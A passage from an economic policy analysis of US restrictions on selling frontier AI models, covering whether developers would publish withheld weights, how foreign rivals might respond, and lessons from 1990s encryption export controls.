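The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The figures in this example are invented. A developer has finished a closed model that would earn m = $100 million a month for L = 6 months, until rivals offer good enough substitutes. The government restricts sales for the first d months, during which approved customers still provide a share f = 0.1 of normal revenue. As long as d is no longer than L, the closed model is worth

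m(L − (1 − f)d).

Without a restriction this comes to $600 million, and each month of restriction takes away $90 million. Publishing the weights at the start would be worth C = $300 million, perhaps through cloud hosting and custom work for businesses. The developer does equally well either way when the restriction lasts

(L − C/m)/(1 − f) = (6 − 3)/0.9,

or about 3.3 months. The cost of training the model doesn't appear because the developer has already spent it.

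The example so far assumes that publishing does not hurt the developer's other products. It probably does, because a customer who can download the developer's best model has little reason to keep paying for an older one. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two papers that found open models priced 70 to 90 per cent lower than equally capable closed ones. If publishing costs the developer $200 million in sales of its existing models, the net value of publishing falls to $100 million, and the break-even restriction rises to about 5.6 months.

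| Length of restriction | Value of staying closed | Better choice if publishing is worth $300 million | Better choice if publishing is worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | Stay closed | Stay closed |
| 1 month | $510 million | Stay closed | Stay closed |
| 3 months | $330 million | Stay closed | Stay closed |
| 4 months | $240 million | Publish | Stay closed |
| 5 months | $150 million | Publish | Stay closed |
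| 6 months | $60 million | Publish | Publish |

The restriction changes the decision only for some developers. If publishing the weights were worth more than $600 million, the developer would publish even without a restriction. If it were worth less than $60 million, the developer would keep them closed even if the restriction lasted all six months, because approved customers would pay more than that. The claim about restricted developers therefore applies to companies for which publishing is worth between $60 million and $600 million.

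Where a company falls depends largely on what else it sells. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which discusses a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, compares free AI models with the spread of open-source software since the early 1990s. Open-source software mostly moved profits to other products rather than destroying them. Companies that controlled distribution, infrastructure or customer relationships usually found ways to make money from it. A cloud company or chip maker could therefore have a large C. A company that depends on selling model access has a smaller C, and it would have to build a hosting or software business before it could earn much from a free model.

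The length of the selling period also matters. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open models have caught up with closed ones and that expensive training no longer protects profits. If that were true, L would be close to zero, and a restriction would take away very little. But Grogan wrote in March, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers see no difference between open and closed models.

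In practice a developer can only guess at L. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the arrival of substitutes as random, with the same chance at any moment. If they take six months on average and publishing is worth $300 million, the break-even restriction in the example is about 4.9 months instead of 3.3. The developer will wait out a longer restriction because there is always some chance that nobody has caught up by the time it may sell again.

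### What stops a restricted developer from publishing

The example assumes that the developer may lawfully publish the weights. An access restriction can cover the weights too, in which case C is worth nothing unless the developer is willing to break the rule or challenge it in court. The June order against Anthropic covered even the company's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Fortune (2026), so publishing the weights would have been legally risky.

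Even if publishing the weights is legal, officials may see it as evasion and retaliate. They might restrict the developer's next model or its older ones, and it would then lose far more than it gained by publishing. If limits on open models ease more slowly, as Lambert predicts in Interconnects, the developer might also replace a short restriction with a longer one.

Most developers also have older models to sell. This raises the cost of publishing, as in the example, but it also makes the restriction less damaging. On 18 June, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion, unchanged from its forecast before the ban. The order did not restrict the company's Opus and Sonnet models, which power its fast-growing coding product. This is one forecaster's estimate, made when most people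 expected the order to be temporary, so it is weak evidence about what a long ban would do.

According to FutureSearch, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for the restricted tier and $25 for Opus. If a customer who can't use the new model buys the same number of tokens from the old one, the developer keeps half the revenue. If the customers who lose access in the example spend half as much on older models during the restriction, they and the approved customers would together provide 55 per cent of normal revenue. Staying closed would then be worth at least $330 million however long the restriction lasted, and publishing the weights for $300 million would never be the better choice. Some customers would buy from a competitor instead, so the real figure could be much lower.

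Sales to approved buyers also raise the break-even length of a restriction. If the government allows enough of these sales to bring in 30 per cent of normal revenue instead of 10, that length rises from 3.3 months to 4.3. Some buyers may pay more than usual, since a security team gains an advantage from a tool that attackers and competitors don't have. Publishing the weights would end that advantage and undo arrangements such as Project Glasswing, which depend on keeping them private.

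Government buyers might want their own copies of the weights. Grogan argues that a state is better off holding a model that no supplier can withdraw. But a developer can license the weights to an agency for a fee, for use on secure machines. The government's wish for control is therefore a reason to license weights privately, and publishing them could lose the developer another paying customer.

The developer can also use its own model. Habibi counts this benefit whether the model is open or closed, because the firm's own applications can run either version. But Habibi leaves out the advantage of having a model that competitors lack. A developer might use it to write software or help build its next model. If exclusive use is worth $20 million a month in the example, it adds $120 million over six months, and the break-even restriction rises to about 4.7 months. A government could also reduce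 this advantage, as the June order did by covering Anthropic's foreign staff.

Most importantly, a developer may expect to get permission soon. FutureSearch's median forecast on 18 June was that the restricted model Fable 5 would return on 22 July, about 40 days after the order. In the example, a closed model would still be worth about $480 million under a restriction of that length, so the developer should wait. But the forecast had a long tail, extending to the end of January 2027, so a developer must weigh a small chance of losing everything against a much larger chance of a brief interruption.

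A restricted firm can also try to shorten the wait by negotiating or lobbying. Habibi finds that a firm with a large lead benefits when open models improve more slowly, and so has an incentive to press for rules that slow them. A sales restriction would strengthen this incentive, because the firm's customers are moving to free models while it waits. The firm might respond by asking the government to restrict its open competitors too, rather than by releasing its own weights.

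Some developers have reasons for secrecy that don't depend on sales. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes a private developer as maximising

profit − χ × expected harm,

where χ is the share of the harm that the developer counts as its own cost, through lawsuits, damage to its reputation or conscience. If publishing would cause an extra $1 billion of expected harm and χ is 0.2, publishing costs the developer $200 million more than the sales figures suggest. That is as much as the lost sales of existing models in the example. With both costs included, publishing would lose money, and no restriction on sales would make it worthwhile.

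Governments make this problem worse by restricting the models that worry them most. A model that officials consider too dangerous to sell is likely to do unusual damage if its weights are published, so C is probably lowest when the restriction is longest. A sales ban does not reduce the misuse risks that Anthropic sees in publishing powerful weights.

Anthropic's legal form gives these concerns some weight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to elect most of the board, so shareholders who wanted to publish a restricted model for the money could not simply outvote the directors. However, the stated purpose is broad enough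 to justify publishing a model the directors believe is safe.

### Short delays and permanent bans

A restriction of about 30 days, the limit on government access in the June executive order, costs the developer in the example $90 million out of $600 million. Publishing would then be the better choice only if the developer expected more than $510 million from it, and a developer expecting that much would have been close to publishing even without the restriction. A ban that lasts for the whole selling period lowers the threshold to $60 million. The claim about restricted developers is therefore much more plausible for a permanent ban, although a company with no profitable use for a free model would still not publish.

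Most real cases lie between these, because nobody knows how long a restriction will last. Suppose the developer expects the restriction to last either one month or the full six. Staying closed is worth $510 million in the first case and $60 million in the second. If publishing is worth $300 million, the developer should publish only if it thinks the chance of the six-month restriction is above about 47 per cent. A government that keeps its plans secret can therefore lead a pessimistic developer to publish, even if the government intends to lift the restriction within weeks.

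Even a pessimistic developer has some reason to wait, since it can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out. Xu and colleagues build this into their theory by allowing a developer to become more open over time but never less. If officials are likely to decide within a few weeks, the developer loses little by waiting and may save hundreds of millions of dollars.

However, the chance to publish later loses value as free models improve. Few people will want to download the restricted model once a free one is better. In Habibi's theory, publishing a model that is worse than the free alternative changes nobody's choice. A developer that waits too long may therefore be unable to sell the model or gain anything by giving it away.

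A government could also delay every new model by a month without banning any. In the example, this would cost the developer 15 per cent of each model's revenue, but it could still run a business selling access. The expected loss is larger if the developer thinks any delay might be extended. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that actions like the June order could happen again and seriously harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers who have lost a model once may hesitate to rely on the next, so m could fall even in months when the developer is free to sell.

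### Building fewer frontier models

The argument so far concerns a model that already exists. The decision to build the next one is different because the developer has not yet spent the money. In Habibi's theory, a firm builds a new model only if the expected value of the better choice, open or closed, exceeds the cost of development. Lower sales reduce that value, so a firm that would publish a finished model may decide not to build another.

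Suppose the next model in the example would cost $450 million to build and would then earn the same $100 million a month. The developer expects a profit of $150 million without a restriction and $60 million with a one-month restriction. With a two-month restriction, it expects to lose $30 million, so it doesn't build the model. It stops investing once the expected restriction passes about 1.7 months, well before the 3.3 months at which it would publish a finished model. Publishing wouldn't make the model worth building, because it would bring in only $300 million. A long restriction could therefore lead the developer to openly release one model it had already trained and then build no new frontier models.

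Larger companies might keep developing new models under a sales restriction. Habibi finds that when good free models already exist, developing new ones is profitable only for firms with many applications of their own. These firms can recover the cost through their other products, so they depend less on permission to sell access.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a contrary theoretical result, in which free open-weight alternatives let customers bargain for lower fees but the provider invests just as much as before. Investment depends on how much the next dollar invested brings in, so lower revenue doesn't always reduce it. A sales restriction discourages investment more than a free competitor does, because it applies only to models above some level of capability. Beyond that level, spending more on a model can reduce what the developer is allowed to earn from it.

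A developer might then invest in models that stay just below the limit. If a review covers only models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as review under the August framework reportedly does, a company could train its next model to be excellent at office work but mediocre at hacking. It could sell that model without waiting for a review, and would still have the same reasons to keep the weights closed.

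## What a foreign rival gains by publishing when American models are withheld

A developer with the second-best model can sell little access to it, because customers who will pay for quality buy the leader's model and those who care mostly about price use a free one. The developer therefore loses few sales by publishing the weights, and doing so may earn it money in other ways. But if US rules take the leader's model off the market, the second-best model becomes the best one anyone can buy. The claim is that foreign developers would then charge for it.

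### Publishing against a stronger seller

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now leads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks Chinese companies publish their models partly out of ideology and partly because they are behind and know that very few people would pay for second-rank models from China (post of 17 July 2026, reproduced in onusoz, 2026). Lambert similarly writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that most Chinese developers mainly want to build the best model they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that they first published because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley.

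Both explanations hold even if the publisher doesn't want to hurt American sellers, although publishing does hurt them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a free model limits prices even for customers who never use it, because they could switch. DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the API price, so any buyer of GPT-4o had a reason to ask for a discount. But DeepSeek earns nothing from that discount. Undercutting benefits the publisher only if it brings in customers or weakens the market leader enough to help the publisher later.

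Habibi's data give some reason to doubt that removing American sellers would change much. Habibi found almost no link between a model's quality and its secrecy after accounting for its lead over the best free model. Withholding closed American models doesn't increase a Chinese model's lead over free ones. It gives the Chinese developer more potential customers, but those customers can still use free models, many of them from its Chinese competitors. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites industry reports that DeepSeek has set the level of Chinese API prices since early 2025. However, Habibi's sample includes no period when the leading closed models were withdrawn from sale, so it can't show how developers would respond.

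### A market with and without American models

In a hypothetical market, a foreign rival that publishes its weights earns $20 million a month from complements such as cloud hosting. If it sells closed access instead, it earns $5 million a month while American models are on sale and $40 million when they are withheld. The rival therefore publishes its weights while it faces American competition and closes its model when it does not.

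This assumes that buyers who lose an American model will rent a Chinese one. They may instead conclude that any government can cut off a hosted foreign model. If closed sales then reach only $15 million, the rival earns more by publishing and continues to do so. This happens only if distrust eliminates more than half of the $40 million in closed sales.

A bar on foreign buyers only, like the June order on paper, has a smaller effect because the rival still faces American competition in the United States. If foreign buyers account for $60 million of the $100 million, the rival earns 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5, or $26 million, from closed access.

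| American models | Do buyers trust a foreign host? | Rival's closed sales, per month | Better choice, if publishing earns $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale everywhere | Either | $5 million | Publish |
| Withheld from everyone | Yes | $40 million | Close |
| Withheld from everyone | No | $15 million | Publish |
| Withheld from foreigners only | Yes | $26 million | Close |
| Withheld from foreigners only | No | $11 million | Publish |

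If foreign buyers made up less than about 43 per cent of the market, the rival would publish even if those buyers fully trusted it. For a Chinese developer, the relevant foreign market is also smaller than it looks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*), so a US restriction removes no competition from those two companies in the developer's home market, where its main competitors are other Chinese firms.

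The $20 million from publishing may also rise. Some customers who lose an American model will download the free one and rent machines to run it. If this doubled the rival's income from complements to $40 million, the rival would earn no more by closing its model than by publishing it, even if buyers fully trusted the rival. The rival may also lack the machines to serve $40 million worth of customers, and Ball lists this shortage among China's reasons for allowing open releases.

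If the American models are only delayed, the rival can sell closed access first and publish its weights later. Suppose its model is useful for six months and the American models are missing for the first two. Publishing at once earns $20 million a month, or $120 million in total. Selling closed access throughout earns $40 million a month for two months and $5 million a month for the next four, or $100 million. Selling for two months and then publishing earns $40 million a month for two months and $20 million a month for the next four, or $160 million. A short American delay could therefore lead a Chinese developer to hold back its weights until the American models return.

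The rival would probably earn less by publishing late, because some developers will have built on another model by then. If late publication earned only $10 million a month, selling first would be no better than publishing at once. The rival would also have to sign up customers within weeks, and convince them to pay for something they expected to get free soon.

Xu and colleagues consider an established seller whose market a competitor might enter. A US restriction could put a Chinese developer in that seller's position abroad. If entry is moderately expensive, the seller limits disclosures that would help a newcomer just enough to make entry unprofitable, then charges a monopoly price. Secrecy can't keep the newcomer out if entry is cheap, as it would be for an American developer that has already built its model and is waiting for permission to return. In that case, a Chinese developer whose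 customers gain little from experience with its model would do best to publish.

### Whether buyers would trust another foreign host

After the June order against Anthropic, several people close to the market predicted a move towards open weights. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least on the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* that a product is much less reliable if it depends on one frontier model that can suddenly disappear.

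Z.ai tried to benefit from this worry. When it released GLM-5.2, days after the order, it wrote that a handful of rules should not be able to take frontier intelligence away. That argument favors downloadable weights, which customers can keep, over access to an API in Beijing. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights and sold only hosted access, it would give up the advantage it had just advertised.

Other reactions suggest that buyers distrust particular suppliers rather than all foreign hosts. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American company with a hosted product, after losing Anthropic's models. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected companies and governments to look at the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere as well as Chinese open models. The United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for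 science and technology told Axios it was too early to tell what the order would do.

Distrust is also hard to separate from price. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) lists cost, the wish for more control and regulatory uncertainty as reasons for the demand for open weights. A customer who chooses open weights to save money might accept a cheap hosted service from the same developer. The example depends on how many buyers would refuse a closed Chinese model as good as the American one they had lost, and none of these accounts measures that.

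### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

The rival's choice also affects people who would never have bought its model, because free foreign weights can replace a capability that an American developer is withholding. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* analyses who has to wait when a developer restricts a model useful for both attack and defence. The restriction delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere.

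Commey considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who will work hard to find a substitute; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, the many companies and volunteers who maintain and protect software. The developer can keep control of the model, let selected defenders use it before publishing the weights, or publish at once, either with safeguards or with almost none.

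Harm depends on the difference between what adversaries and defenders can do:

capability gap = Δ₀ + q_S X_S − (q_D + ηn) X_D

X_S becomes 1 when adversaries get the model or a good substitute, and X_D does the same for defenders. Before that, each is 0. The terms q_S and q_D are the abilities each group gains, Δ₀ is the gap at the start, n is how many defenders the policy reaches, and η is how much their separate efforts add. A large gap can do disproportionately more harm than a small one. Social welfare under a policy is then

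W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

where b is the benefit from using the model, H is expected harm including opportunistic misuse, ρ is the rate at which later years count for less, and I is a one-time loss from anything nobody can reverse, such as publishing weights.

To keep the mathematics simple, Commey assumes that the developer sticks to its announced policy and that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute, regardless of whether the other has found one. Commey also assumes that a substitute either works or doesn't, and that skilled adversaries can remove any safeguards. In the baseline, which uses illustrative rates rather than estimates, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

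Under these assumptions, a restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it then helps defenders more. At the baseline rates, adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year anyway, so publishing raises their chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points, compared with 50 points for defenders. This can reverse if the model is more useful to adversaries. In another of Commey's cases, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much from the model, and publishing helps them slightly more than it helps defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so they gain nearly the whole capability.

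A simplified version of the theory gives a threshold. Let θ be the loss from publishing if adversaries had no other source, divided by the total harm they would do if they held the capability from the start. If θ is between 0 and 1, publishing is better than keeping control when adversaries find substitutes faster than

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

With Commey's ρ of 0.35 and a θ of 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so control is better only if adversaries would take more than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. The threshold falls if wider access makes defenders more productive. There may also be no threshold, because severe opportunistic misuse can make control better, and large benefits from access can make publishing better, regardless of how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

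Early access for selected defenders helps only if they finish their protective work before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. With deployment rate μ, adversaries' rate λ_S and a window of τ years, the chance of this is

[μ / (μ + λ_S)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

At Commey's baseline rates, a 30-day window gives selected defenders an 18 per cent chance of deploying in time, while a year gives them 70 per cent. If defenders are slow and adversaries quick, even an unlimited window may not help them much.

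In the baseline, early access for defenders followed by publication does best, with a window of 1.72 years. Safeguarded publication is close behind, control is third, and publication with minimal safeguards is last. Commey then varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded publication did best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access in 31.3 per cent, control in 18.3 per cent and minimal safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Control did best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with wide ones.

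The patterns are more informative than the totals. Control did best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 per cent in the highest. It did worse as adversaries found substitutes faster. Withholding therefore works best against casual attackers who have no alternative. When determined adversaries already have a substitute and defenders don't, it backfires unless preventing casual misuse and irreversible losses is worth more than the defence it gives up.

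Commey treats the rates as fixed, but they would change if a foreign rival responded to the restriction. Suppose free foreign models account for 0.50 of the defenders' rate of 0.70 but only 0.30 of the adversaries' 0.95, because adversaries can also steal weights or distil hosted models. If the rival stopped publishing, the defenders' average wait would rise from 1.4 years to 5, while the adversaries' would rise only from just over 1 year to about 1.5. Casual attackers would also lose their free model, which could justify the defenders' longer wait. But if foreign developers also withheld their models, as an American official might hope, American defenders might be slowed the most.

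The foreign rival has little reason to weigh how its release decisions affect others. As Commey notes, a developer can publish too freely when openness turns a competitor's product into a cheap commodity and outsiders bear the harm from misuse. It can also keep too much closed when secrecy protects its revenue. A rival that closes its model because American competition has disappeared may therefore make the world safer or less safe, depending on who loses access.

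### Whether free models discourage American investment

In his post, Ball mainly warned about investment, arguing that open-weight models "deter further AI capex" (spending on data centres and chips) and so slow progress. He thought that if they dominated, AI could become something the state provides rather than a market product, which he called "full AI communism".

Lambert supports open models but agrees with Ball that they reduce investment in closed ones. Strong free models limit what closed developers can charge, which leaves them less profit to put into the next model. Investors then expect less from these companies and give them less money. Lambert doesn't think this will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies, and he welcomes somewhat slower progress because it gives society more time to adapt.

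In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) disagrees with Ball about both investment and the state. Stout points out that private developers supply open-source software without any government taking over. The free operating system Linux copied much of what Windows did, and companies still made fortunes from Android and cloud computing, which were built on Linux. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position, because free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and customers who switch have decided that the best models aren't worth the extra price.

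The contradiction isn't as clear as Stout suggests. Customers may value a better model highly and still refuse to pay much for it if they expect a free equivalent in four months. Its developer could then lose money even if the model was worth more to society than it cost to build. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because many contributors improved it gradually, whereas one company has to pay for a frontier training run in advance.

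Prices have moved as Ball would expect. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that OpenAI would cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by 80 and 20 per cent and that Anthropic had abandoned a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. But investment has not yet fallen. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that use of both open and closed models grew after R1 appeared and that demand for computing did not fall. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, cites estimates that four large American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and would spend more than $400 billion in 2026. This suggests that any effect of Chinese competition on investment has been small compared with everything else driving it. It doesn't refute Ball, because the companies might have spent even more without that competition.

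If free models do discourage investment, a foreign rival still has a reason to undercut American developers during a temporary US restriction. Those developers still have older models to sell and still need investors to believe in their future revenue. A free model released during the restriction can lower that expected revenue by taking customers who would otherwise have waited for the withheld models. Undercutting loses its purpose only if the American companies are unlikely to resume selling their newest models.

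### The dumping charge

Ball mentioned China's usual practice of "aggressive exports" as a minor reason for its openness. Stout thinks this points to dumping as a more plausible complaint against Chinese developers than communism. He describes dumping as a state-backed rival distributing a product below cost to damage another country's industry. The usual remedy is a tariff, which is hard to apply to a free download. OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* reports that the US Trade Representative was scrutinizing how China spreads its AI, but predicts that any attempt to limit open weights will face problems that earlier protectionist measures did not.

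Whether free weights are priced below cost depends on whether the cost of training is counted. Another download costs the developer almost nothing, but training the model costs a great deal, and a price of zero recovers none of that. The state does help, and Luong says that some Chinese provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half and that Beijing subsidises access to models. But Luong also says prices are low for a commercial reason, because Chinese consumers don't like paying for software.

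Stout's main objection concerns recoupment. A company that sells at a loss to drive out competitors needs to raise its prices later to recover its losses, and Stout finds it hard to see how a developer that gives away weights could do this. Recoupment is normally a test for predatory pricing in competition law, but Stout himself describes a trade complaint as a matter of underpricing and injury, so a dumping case might succeed without it. The test is still useful for judging motive, because a company has little reason to sell at a loss if it can't recover the money.

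In the invented example, the rival earns $20 million a month if it publishes and $5 million if it doesn't, so publishing is its best choice even if it never gains a monopoly. Suspecting a developer of predatory pricing makes sense only if it would earn more now by charging for its model.

A developer can't raise the price of weights that are already public, but it can keep its next model closed, so Stout may be too quick to say that such a developer has no way to recover its losses. In May 2026, technical staff at Moonshot told a visitor that the researchers favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Lambert thinks Chinese economic planners want wide adoption first and profits later, as with cars and solar panels.

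A rival can also gain by supplying the chips and cloud services used with its models. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China was repeating its strategy with Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, by offering cheap infrastructure along with the models. A country that builds its systems around Chinese chips and cloud services may find it expensive to switch, even though the model itself can run anywhere.

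The old free models would limit both kinds of profit. If a customer thinks the last free model is worth $60 a month and its closed successor $75, the developer can charge at most $15 more than it costs to run the free one. Chinese competitors lower that limit further. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, began to publish some of its flagship weights after pursuing a closed strategy. If other developers keep publishing, a closed successor has to stay better than all of their free models.

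### Whether US restrictions could provide the missing profits

A company that wants to recover its losses in this way has to drive its competitors out and then keep them out. US restrictions could drive them out at no cost to the company. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on American releases could let Chinese companies win the competition for foreign sales.

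Suppose instead that publishing earns only $2 million a month while closed access earns $5 million. A rival that publishes for a year gives up $36 million. The US then withholds American models, and the rival closes its next model and earns $40 million a month. A rival that had always charged would also gain from the restriction, but suppose it would earn only $20 million a month because it has fewer users and a weaker reputation. The year of free models then accounts for the other $20 million a month, which recovers the $36 million in less than two months.

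If buyers distrust foreign hosts, the return could be far smaller. The earlier free releases might raise closed sales only from $10 million to $15 million a month, and the rival would need more than seven months to recover its $36 million. The restriction would also have to last that long, which a Chinese developer can't control. If the developer raises its prices sharply, American companies have a new argument for asking Washington to let them back in.

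A longer restriction could give the rival more lasting protection by weakening American developers. If these developers expect further bans and build fewer frontier models, the models they release once the restriction ends may be little better than what the rival already sells. Free Chinese models would add to the damage if Ball is right about investment. Stout's objection would then be weaker, because American policy would have helped create the market power that free weights could not create alone.

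The remaining obstacle to closing models is competition among Chinese developers. If two of them close equally good models and split the $40 million without cutting prices, each earns $20 million, no more than publishing earned in the original example. If a third publishes, both earn less. Each developer therefore has a reason to let the others close first, unless the government coordinates them. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research organisation, suggests the Chinese state may eventually coordinate them, once a few developers dominate at home, foreign users depend on Chinese systems, and free models can push prices down little further. It expects such restrictions to begin around late 2028, perhaps with delayed releases abroad or limits on access to the most capable models.

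## What earlier export controls did to rivals and to open publication

Before it restricted AI models, the United States limited exports of encryption software in the 1990s, tightened controls on industrial goods for China in 2007, and began restricting exports of AI chips in 2022. These cases give some evidence of how foreign rivals respond when the government restricts American sellers. The encryption controls also affected people who wanted to publish encryption software for free.

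### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the US government originally classed nearly all encryption as munitions and generally let companies export only products with 40-bit keys. Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but software companies said making separate products for foreign customers was impractical.

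When the Commerce Department took over commercial encryption controls from the State Department in late 1996, it denied encryption software the exemption that its regulations gave to most publicly available software. It also treated posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach as an export. Printed code stayed exempt, so a program that needed a licence on a disk could be exported in a book without one. Today's exclusion for published model weights comes from the same body of regulations. Commerce could therefore try to deny that exclusion to frontier models, although it would probably face a free-speech challenge.

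The mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought such a challenge over an encryption program that filled fewer than four printed pages. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, with no firm deadline and no court review. But the court withdrew the opinion months later when it agreed to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back to a lower court because Commerce had just relaxed the rules.

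These rulings offer limited help to publishers of model weights. The Ninth Circuit declined to say whether object code, the ones and zeros that source code is translated into so a computer can run it, counts as expression. Weights are closer to object code than to source code, because people can't read them as they read a program. If a court did treat weights as speech, though, the rulings' criticism of unlimited discretion would apply fairly well to an unpublished framework for reviewing AI models.

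The people who fought for the right to publish were mostly individuals rather than companies that had lost sales. Bernstein and Peter Junger were academics, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann was criminally investigated for putting encryption software on the internet. Companies had more to lose by annoying the government. The Ninth Circuit quoted a 1996 report in which software vendors said their dependence on export officials discouraged them from even complaining in public. This is weak evidence against the idea that a company barred from selling will publish instead, because the rules restricted online publication too.

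### How foreign encryption companies responded

Foreign companies took advantage of the controls. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit American standard. Some foreign companies' websites warned customers that American products came with red tape and weak encryption.

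Brokat, a German company that gained more than most, broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It soon had half the European market, according to a 1998 report to the US government quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. It used that position to sell other banking and commerce software, so encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue.

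The product count is weaker evidence than Brokat's story. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the survey, which counted products rather than sales. The internet was growing quickly, so foreign companies would have made more encryption products even without the controls. Commerce and the National Security Agency found in an earlier study that American software still dominated world markets in 1996.

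Brokat's history gives some support to the claim that foreign developers will charge for their models when American sellers are restricted. The company built a business by selling what American companies were not allowed to export. A Chinese AI developer might try the same, but it would have to compete with free models from other Chinese developers.

### Why the United States relaxed the encryption rules

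The government relaxed the rules in stages. In December 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit products to most of the world and stronger ones to banks and some other businesses. In September 1999 it announced a much broader change. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce agency that later became BIS, put that change into effect with *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies could then sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers outside a few sanctioned countries, usually after a technical review. They could start selling 30 days after submitting a complete request, unless the agency objected.

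Published source code needed no review. The developer only had to send the agency a copy or its web address. In October, a rule in the Federal Register (2000) extended this treatment to object code compiled from that source code. The government had previously denied encryption the usual exemption for published software, but it now regulated published encryption code more lightly than commercial products. The August 2026 framework reportedly makes a similar distinction between open and closed AI models.

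In the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), officials said they made the change to respond to foreign competition and help American companies keep their technological lead. But they also maintained that only a few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and that the controls worked, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's 35 countries. Congress was also pressing for change, and a House bill to loosen the controls had 258 co-sponsors, more than half of the chamber. The government also risked losing in court.

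By then officials rarely refused a licence. In fiscal 1999 they approved 1,517 applications and denied 20. The controls probably hurt exporters mainly through delay, paperwork and sales they never tried to make. A 30-day review of AI models could likewise have more effect by creating uncertainty than by blocking models.

Anyone who has encryption software or published model weights can copy them. A developer can switch off a hosted model, but an American company could not withdraw encryption software already running on a customer's computer. Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas matching a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars and many chips. A foreign company can therefore replace one quickly only if it already has a model nearly as good.

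### The 2007 China Rule

The best statistical evidence on how Chinese firms respond to export controls comes from a rule on physical goods. In June 2007, BIS began requiring American exporters to get a licence for certain products if they knew, or should have known, that the Chinese military would use them. BIS cut the list from 77 customs categories in its draft to 59 after reviewing their military usefulness, the volume of American exports and the availability of substitutes elsewhere.

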